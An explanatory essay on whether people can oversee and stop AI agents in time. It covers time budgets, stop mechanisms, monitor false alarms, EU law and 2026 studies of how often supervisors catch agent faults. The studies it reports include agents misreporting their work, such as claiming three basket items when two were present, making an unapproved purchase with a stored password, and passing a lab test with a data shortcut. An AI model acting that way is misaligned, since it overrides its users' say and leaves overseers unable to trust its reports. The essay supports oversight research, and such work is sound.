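An operator who is looking at the controls can still fail to stop a fault if they can't tell which problem to deal with first. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false sensor reading of the angle at which the wing met the air activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail.

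When Boeing assessed the risk of unintended MCAS activation, it assumed that pilots would recognise it and take "immediate action". Federal guidance allowed this assumption, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail surface and not the sensor fault that could cause it, so the pilots did not face the fault's other effects. In the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

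The crews could use cutout switches to turn off the motor that MCAS used. On the flight before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same sensor fault, used the switches after several nose-down movements, and landed safely. On the next flight, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but only partly the last few times. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second crash appears to have used the switches, but the aircraft remained hard to hold level, and the flight data suggest that the switches were later turned back on.

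The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce. It also called for cockpit tools that show pilots which action is most urgent. In the announcement, the NTSB's chairman stressed that the recommendations addressed the assumptions behind the design and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

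A company could repeat Boeing's mistake if it tests a stop button for AI agents using only one alarm. When a single tile turns red in an otherwise quiet test, the operator may stop the agent within seconds. In a real data leak, the same fault might also set off network, login and spending alarms, and the operator would have to work out that they had one cause. The agent should also stay stopped. MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, and software that automatically restarts stopped agents would put an operator in a similar position.

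### A time budget for an agent

An operator can prevent irreversible harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to the irreversible act.

All these times are measured from the first visible sign of the fault. Detection time includes any software delay and the time the operator takes to notice the fault. Decision time covers understanding the fault and choosing a response, and stopping time lasts until the command takes effect.

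Suppose one agent is preparing an email to 50,000 customers and starts adding people who have opted out. The agent needs five minutes to assemble the list before it sends anything. Another agent writes a command that transfers money to the wrong account. At 50 tokens a second, it writes the 40-token command in 0.8 seconds, and the payment goes through 0.2 seconds later. In the table, the operator is assumed to read the first agent's log but to stop the second agent without reading anything.

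| Stage | Email | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks the fault | 5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Operator notices the mark | 10 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Operator reads 200 words of the log | 50 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Operator chooses and presses stop | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Stop takes effect | 5 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Total | 72 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Time to the irreversible act | 300 seconds | 1 second |

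An operator who is watching can stop the email with almost four minutes to spare, but can't stop the transfer in time, even without judging whether it is wrong. A better display would not solve this, because choosing and pressing stop already takes the whole second available.

The totals are also only typical values. Takeover times are skewed, with some people taking much longer than average. Suppose the time taken to respond to the email follows a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed times, with a median of 72 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. The operator would be too late in about 0.2 per cent of cases with five minutes available, but in about 15 per cent with two minutes.

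Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. They compared the time budgets recommended in driving studies with the times drivers took, and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also found that too much time can make takeovers worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

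### Buying more time

Holding a risky action until someone approves it removes the deadline. In the earlier example of 200 agents, holding one action in 10,000 produced about 115 requests per eight-hour shift. At a minute each, they would take the operator almost two hours. Holding one action in 1,000 would produce 19 hours of work per shift, enough to need three operators. The agents also have to wait, and an operator who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

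A delay requires less effort from the operator, because the action goes ahead automatically unless someone cancels it. With a two-minute delay, an operator could read the log before a bank transfer went through. But if the operator misses the warning, no one else will see it, and the money leaves the account. Delays are practical only for selected actions. An agent that takes 12 actions a minute spends five seconds on each, so if every action were delayed by two minutes, each one would take 25 times as long.

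Developers can sometimes make the action itself reversible. If agents move deleted files to a holding folder for 30 days, an operator has a month to discover a mistake. At 50 gigabytes of deletions a day, the folder would hold 1,500 gigabytes, which is usually affordable. Recovery is harder when other agents may have acted on the change in the meantime, because someone would have to undo their work too. Developers can't make a password leak reversible, although changing the password may limit the damage.

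A system could also use cameras to pause agents when the operator looks away. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted the operator and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. If operators looked away for 34 per cent of the time, as in Tempe, 200 agents would lose 544 of their 1,600 working hours in a shift. Pausing only agents that were about to do something irreversible would lose less time. Cameras also can't establish that operators understand what they are looking at, and operators may object to having their eyes constantly monitored.

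The fastest protection is a default stop, in which software halts an agent as soon as a monitor raises an alarm and a person decides later whether it may continue. In the transfer example, marking the fault and stopping the agent would take 0.3 seconds, well within the available second. The staff time required depends on the number of false alarms. The deception probe in the earlier example raised 9,990 of them in a shift at its looser threshold. If a person needed two minutes to check and restart the agent after each one, the work would take 333 hours. At the strictest threshold, 100 false alarms would take just over three hours, but the probe would miss 40 per cent of the deceptive responses.

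Pausing an agent can itself cause damage. An agent halted halfway through a database update may leave the records inconsistent, so developers need to decide in advance where it can safely stop.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Stopping an agent at its first error may also prevent it from correcting the error itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 records of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across several applications. They identified 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 (52 per cent) without outside help. In one case, an agent looking up a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. It recognised the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's website three steps after that.

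| | Browser and desktop tasks | Separate set of web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Recovered without help | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median time to recover | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Longest time to recover | 78 steps | 48 steps |

When an error is harmless for the moment, these figures suggest that it is worth waiting, but only briefly. In the larger set of tasks, about half of the recoveries came within two steps. If an error remains after that, the agent's chance of recovering falls from 55 to roughly 38 per cent.

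The decision also depends on the cost of each mistake. If agents recover from a share *r* of errors, stopping at once is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*) × harm from an unrecovered error > cost of stopping.

At a recovery rate of 52 per cent, stopping the agent is worthwhile only if its mistake would do a little more than twice as much harm as the interruption. A misplaced city name rarely does that much harm, but a transfer to the wrong account almost always does. The recovery rate is of little use when an act is irreversible, because an agent that recognises a mistaken transfer two steps later can't take the money back.

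Duan and colleagues also built a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59 to 75 per cent of the lasting errors, depending on the model behind the agent, and about 30 per cent of its warnings were about errors that the agent later corrected. An operator could use these predictions to choose which agents to check first, but the program misses too many lasting errors for the operator to rely on it alone when deciding when to stop an agent.

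The study's results are hard to apply to fast oversight because it measured recovery in steps, and a step may take a second or a minute. Nobody intervened in the recorded runs, so the results also do not show whether stopping the agents would have improved outcomes. Recovery rates varied from 46 to 66 per cent among the three models tested on the larger set of tasks, and newer models may differ.

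### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to monitor the system and to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These duties apply as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

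Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers have postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or the justice system, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many agents will not count as high-risk, and argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to run largely without people.

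Article 14 does not specify how many seconds an operator must have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* argues that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the control to do it, and warns that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they could not prevent. A stop button would give the operator control over the five-minute email but not the one-second transfer. For oversight of the transfer to be effective, the provider would have to add a hold, a delay or an automatic stop.

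## What happened when people supervised AI agents

A stop button prevents harm only if the operator recognises that something is wrong. Several studies from 2026 asked people to supervise current AI agents or check their work, and two measured how many faults people found. In both, people had minutes for each judgement, so an operator with only seconds would probably find fewer.

### Code with a hidden fault

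In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people produce short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person completed six tasks, each with a written list of requirements. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

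One program had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, and the silently defective version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the defect, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no rate. Participants could hardly have overlooked these failures, since they could not hand over the code until the checks passed. The paper also doesn't report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so readers can't calculate d′ from the results.

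Some silent defects were much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 people resolved the one about refunds, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. Beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an employer should not assume that someone who delegates to agents every day is good at checking their work.

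### Where the checking broke down

Few participants accepted the code without looking at it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Step | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delivers code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Person does more than run the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Person examines a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
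| This produces evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Person recognises the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Person repairs it | 26 | 87% |

People resolved two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was in choosing what to examine. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five others they had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not understand what it meant.

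An operator who opens a suspicious agent's log could fail in the same ways. Reading the log is a general check, like running the supplied example. But to find out that an agent is deleting the wrong folder, the operator has to compare the folder's name with the one in the instructions.

### Confidence, gaze and heart rate

People who missed a silent defect were usually confident that the code met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. In the first half of the session, average confidence was almost the same whether people resolved the defect (4.30) or missed it (4.12). A company that ordered a second review whenever the first reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower would have rechecked only 9 of the 43 programs with missed defects.

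People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 when people resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than people who gave low ones. A supervisor would therefore need several ratings from the same person to interpret a low one.

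Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. They were not typing for 62 per cent of the time when they resolved the defect and 43 per cent when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, so software that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could interrupt the people checking most carefully.

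Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Participants made fewer fixations when they resolved a defect (147 a minute) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made about 7 more fixations a minute during the successful task. The overall difference may therefore reflect who tended to find defects more than what people do when they find one. After the researchers adjusted for time on the task and other factors, gaze was not a reliable sign of success. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish the outcomes either.

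These were averages over whole tasks, so they could have hidden a brief change at the moment of discovery. Even so, they give a company little reason to rely on an eye tracker to tell whether an operator is noticing faults. An operator could look straight at a fault and not report it, as some radiologists did with the gorilla.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

Obvious failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

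If this holds up, a single artificial fault would do little to help an operator on a quiet shift, because the next uneventful case might undo its effect. Supervisors would have to insert such faults often.

Feedback may have had a longer-lasting effect. Halfway through the session, participants learned which of their first three programs had failed. They resolved 28 per cent of the silent defects before this and 51 per cent afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, which few people would suspect in ordinary work.

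### Faster inspection, the same errors found

Programmers can test code, but people have to check many agents' answers by retracing the agents' steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent uses a web browser. It displays the agent's plan, a written record of each action and screenshots of the pages visited.

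In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Person and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that three items were in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

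The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the list. The designs were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make this mistake more likely, because the sequence of steps may be sensible even if the agent carried out one of them badly.

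For the final study, the researchers combined the list with the full record. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met according to its own record, and clicking the tick opened the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes per answer.

| | Old interface | New interface |
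|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found no more errors with the new interface, despite the small gain in accuracy. Each percentage covers 48 judgements, so people were right 35 times with the old interface and 37 times with the new one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of judgement imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but mistakenly rejected two fewer good answers with the new one.

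People were therefore faster and more confident, but missed just as many errors. The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's record even where it was wrong, so a requirement the agent had falsely claimed to meet still got a green tick. Similarly, when the medical study described earlier coloured uncertain words, people agreed with the model more often but were no more accurate.

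The study had only 12 participants, too few to establish the size of these effects. The margin of error for the time saved includes zero, and the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is only just distinguishable from zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. An operator in a hurry could not check answers this way.

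### Stepping in while the agent works

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people supervising a live agent. Each person completed 20 web tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget or checking a game's trade-in value. Participants could pause the agent at any time, take some steps themselves and hand control back.

| | Set tasks | Tasks people chose |
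|---|---|---|
| Steps by the agent | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Steps by the person | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent's time | 93.1 seconds | 71.7 seconds |
| Person's time | 23.9 seconds | 13.8 seconds |

The agent took about 12 or 13 seconds per step, so people had roughly that long to decide whether to intervene. This is much closer to fast oversight than checking a finished program is.

People said they intervened mainly when the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself, when it was heading for a result they didn't want, or when it was struggling with a complicated page that they could handle more easily themselves. When the agent was heading for an unwanted result, it was often because the person had not stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some of the corrections may have been unnecessary, since agents often recover from errors on their own.

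Huq and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they shared the work:

- Hands-off users hardly ever stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and regularly alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users made short interventions, often early in the task, and consistently handed control back.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

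An interface that asks everyone for approval equally often is therefore likely to annoy some people and give others too little control. The study did not count the errors people missed, so we can't tell from it how well each style of supervision worked. A hands-off user may have had a reliable agent or may have overlooked its mistakes.

With these figures, the fan-out formula overestimates how many such agents one person could supervise. For an operator who spends 23.9 seconds acting for every 93.1 seconds of the agent's work, it gives 93.1/23.9 + 1, or about 4.9 agents. But the participants also spent part of those 93.1 seconds watching the agent to see whether they needed to act.

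An agent that could predict when its user would want to intervene could ask for help at those moments and spare the user from watching. Huq and colleagues trained language models to make this prediction. Their best model was right at 85 per cent of steps, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention, because people seldom intervened. That rule would be useless in practice because it would never ask for help. The model scored 0.30 on F1, a measure that combines the share of interventions that a model predicts with the share of its predicted interventions that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the model would predict three in ten interventions, and seven in ten of its requests for help would come at the wrong step.

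Sixteen people later used an agent that asked for help in this way, and they rated it 36.8 per cent better on average than earlier participants had rated the original. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original, so the two sets of ratings came largely from different people. The ratings are also weak evidence of safety, because a model that learns from people's interventions learns to continue wherever they let the agent continue, including at any mistakes they missed.

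### Too much information and too little

People have to understand what an agent is doing to know when to step in. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) gave 14 people half an hour to design an agent's behaviour for a coffee chain's website and watch it run. Participants could choose how much the agent displayed about its actions and reasoning, and could have the page highlight each button or link for five seconds before the agent used it.

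One participant made the agent describe every action as fully as possible and found that it produced far too much text. Another displayed only the names of actions. When this agent had to recommend drinks with oat milk, it opened one section of the menu after another, and the participant could not tell what its strategy was or whether it was working properly. A third found the agent's reasoning helpful after a decision, but while the agent ran, struggled to tell whether it was still thinking or had already decided and was waiting for the page to load.

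The same participant also saw the agent enter a stored password to make a purchase without asking. Seeing this on the screen did not give the participant a say in it, but a confirmation step before every purchase would have.

Some participants in Liang and colleagues' study found the highlights on the page easy to follow. That fits research on visual search, because a highlight shows people where to look without making them read. The study did not measure how quickly or accurately people noticed faults. Its participants were also designing the agents, so they wanted more detail than an ordinary user might.

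### Signs that an expert can check at a glance

An operator who knows the work well may need very little information. Data & Society observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of the left and right legs as two coloured lines. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, he would know at once that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

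Like the displays of a plant's physical constraints, this graph shows a relation that must hold whatever method the agent uses, and it has the same weakness. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others 1. An agent that confuses the two attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the lines still alternate, so the graph looks normal.

Another agent had to calculate how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Instead it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed the laboratory's test. The team found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

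The laboratory's team set the tasks, let the agents run and studied the records afterwards, rather than watching continuously. Reading such records also takes time. Data & Society describes five agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 238 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read them.

### What the studies have in common

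| Study | What people supervised | People | Time available or taken | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Newly written code | 36 | About 6 to 11 minutes per task | 39% of silent defects |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Finished web research | 12 | About 4 minutes per answer | 54% with either interface |
| Huq and colleagues | A live web agent | 20 | 12 to 13 seconds per agent step | Not measured |
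| Liang and colleagues | A live shopping agent | 14 | 30 minutes to design and run it | Not measured |
| Data & Society | Records of finished laboratory tasks | One team | After the run | Not measured |

The two detection rates come from people who had minutes and knew that their task was to judge the result. Half of the answers in one study and two-thirds of the programs in the other contained faults. An operator watching a live system would have less time and expect fewer faults, and both make misses more likely. On the other hand, participants had little at stake. One programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the consequences had been serious.

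The studies that came closest to fast oversight did not measure the faults people missed. The ParallelPilot study did not either, and relied on developers' own ratings. Such ratings are poor evidence that people caught faults, given how confident the programmers were about defective code.

### Can human oversight of agents work?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that someone has to assess an agent's actions as they happen, but agents also make this harder. Data & Society points out that people value agents for working on their own, so an agent loses much of its value if its user has to review every action. A more reliable agent can also be harder to oversee, because its user grows complacent.

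One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues had examined an AI system's work closely at first, but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Others let an agent work while they did something else. Some of this was a sensible choice, since they checked less when little depended on the result. But several only realised they had not been checking when something went wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* takes the more hopeful view that people can oversee AI if they have the necessary understanding and control. The programmers' results partly support this view. Advanced programmers resolved more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did, though they still missed 43 per cent, and detection improved after feedback.

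Better interface design had mixed results. The improved Magentic-UI interface organised the evidence well and saved time, but people found no more errors with it. A failed check with an explanation, however, led people straight to the defect. This may be because the failed check tested the code itself, whereas the green ticks showed only what the agent had reported about its work. Designers could therefore help most by making hidden faults visible. If the automatic checks had included a charge with an equal refund, the missing refunds would have made a check fail.

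Someone has to think of that test beforehand, and nobody can think of every test. Each added check could also make people more confident that code which passes is correct. One programmer in the study assumed the code was correct when the tests passed. A display listing the requirements that no test covered might counter this by showing people where they still needed to use their own judgement. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it.

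Data & Society places much of the responsibility with the companies that build and use agents. It asks builders to show people the few signs that would let them recognise a failure in time, instead of everything the system can log. It asks the organisations using agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to act.
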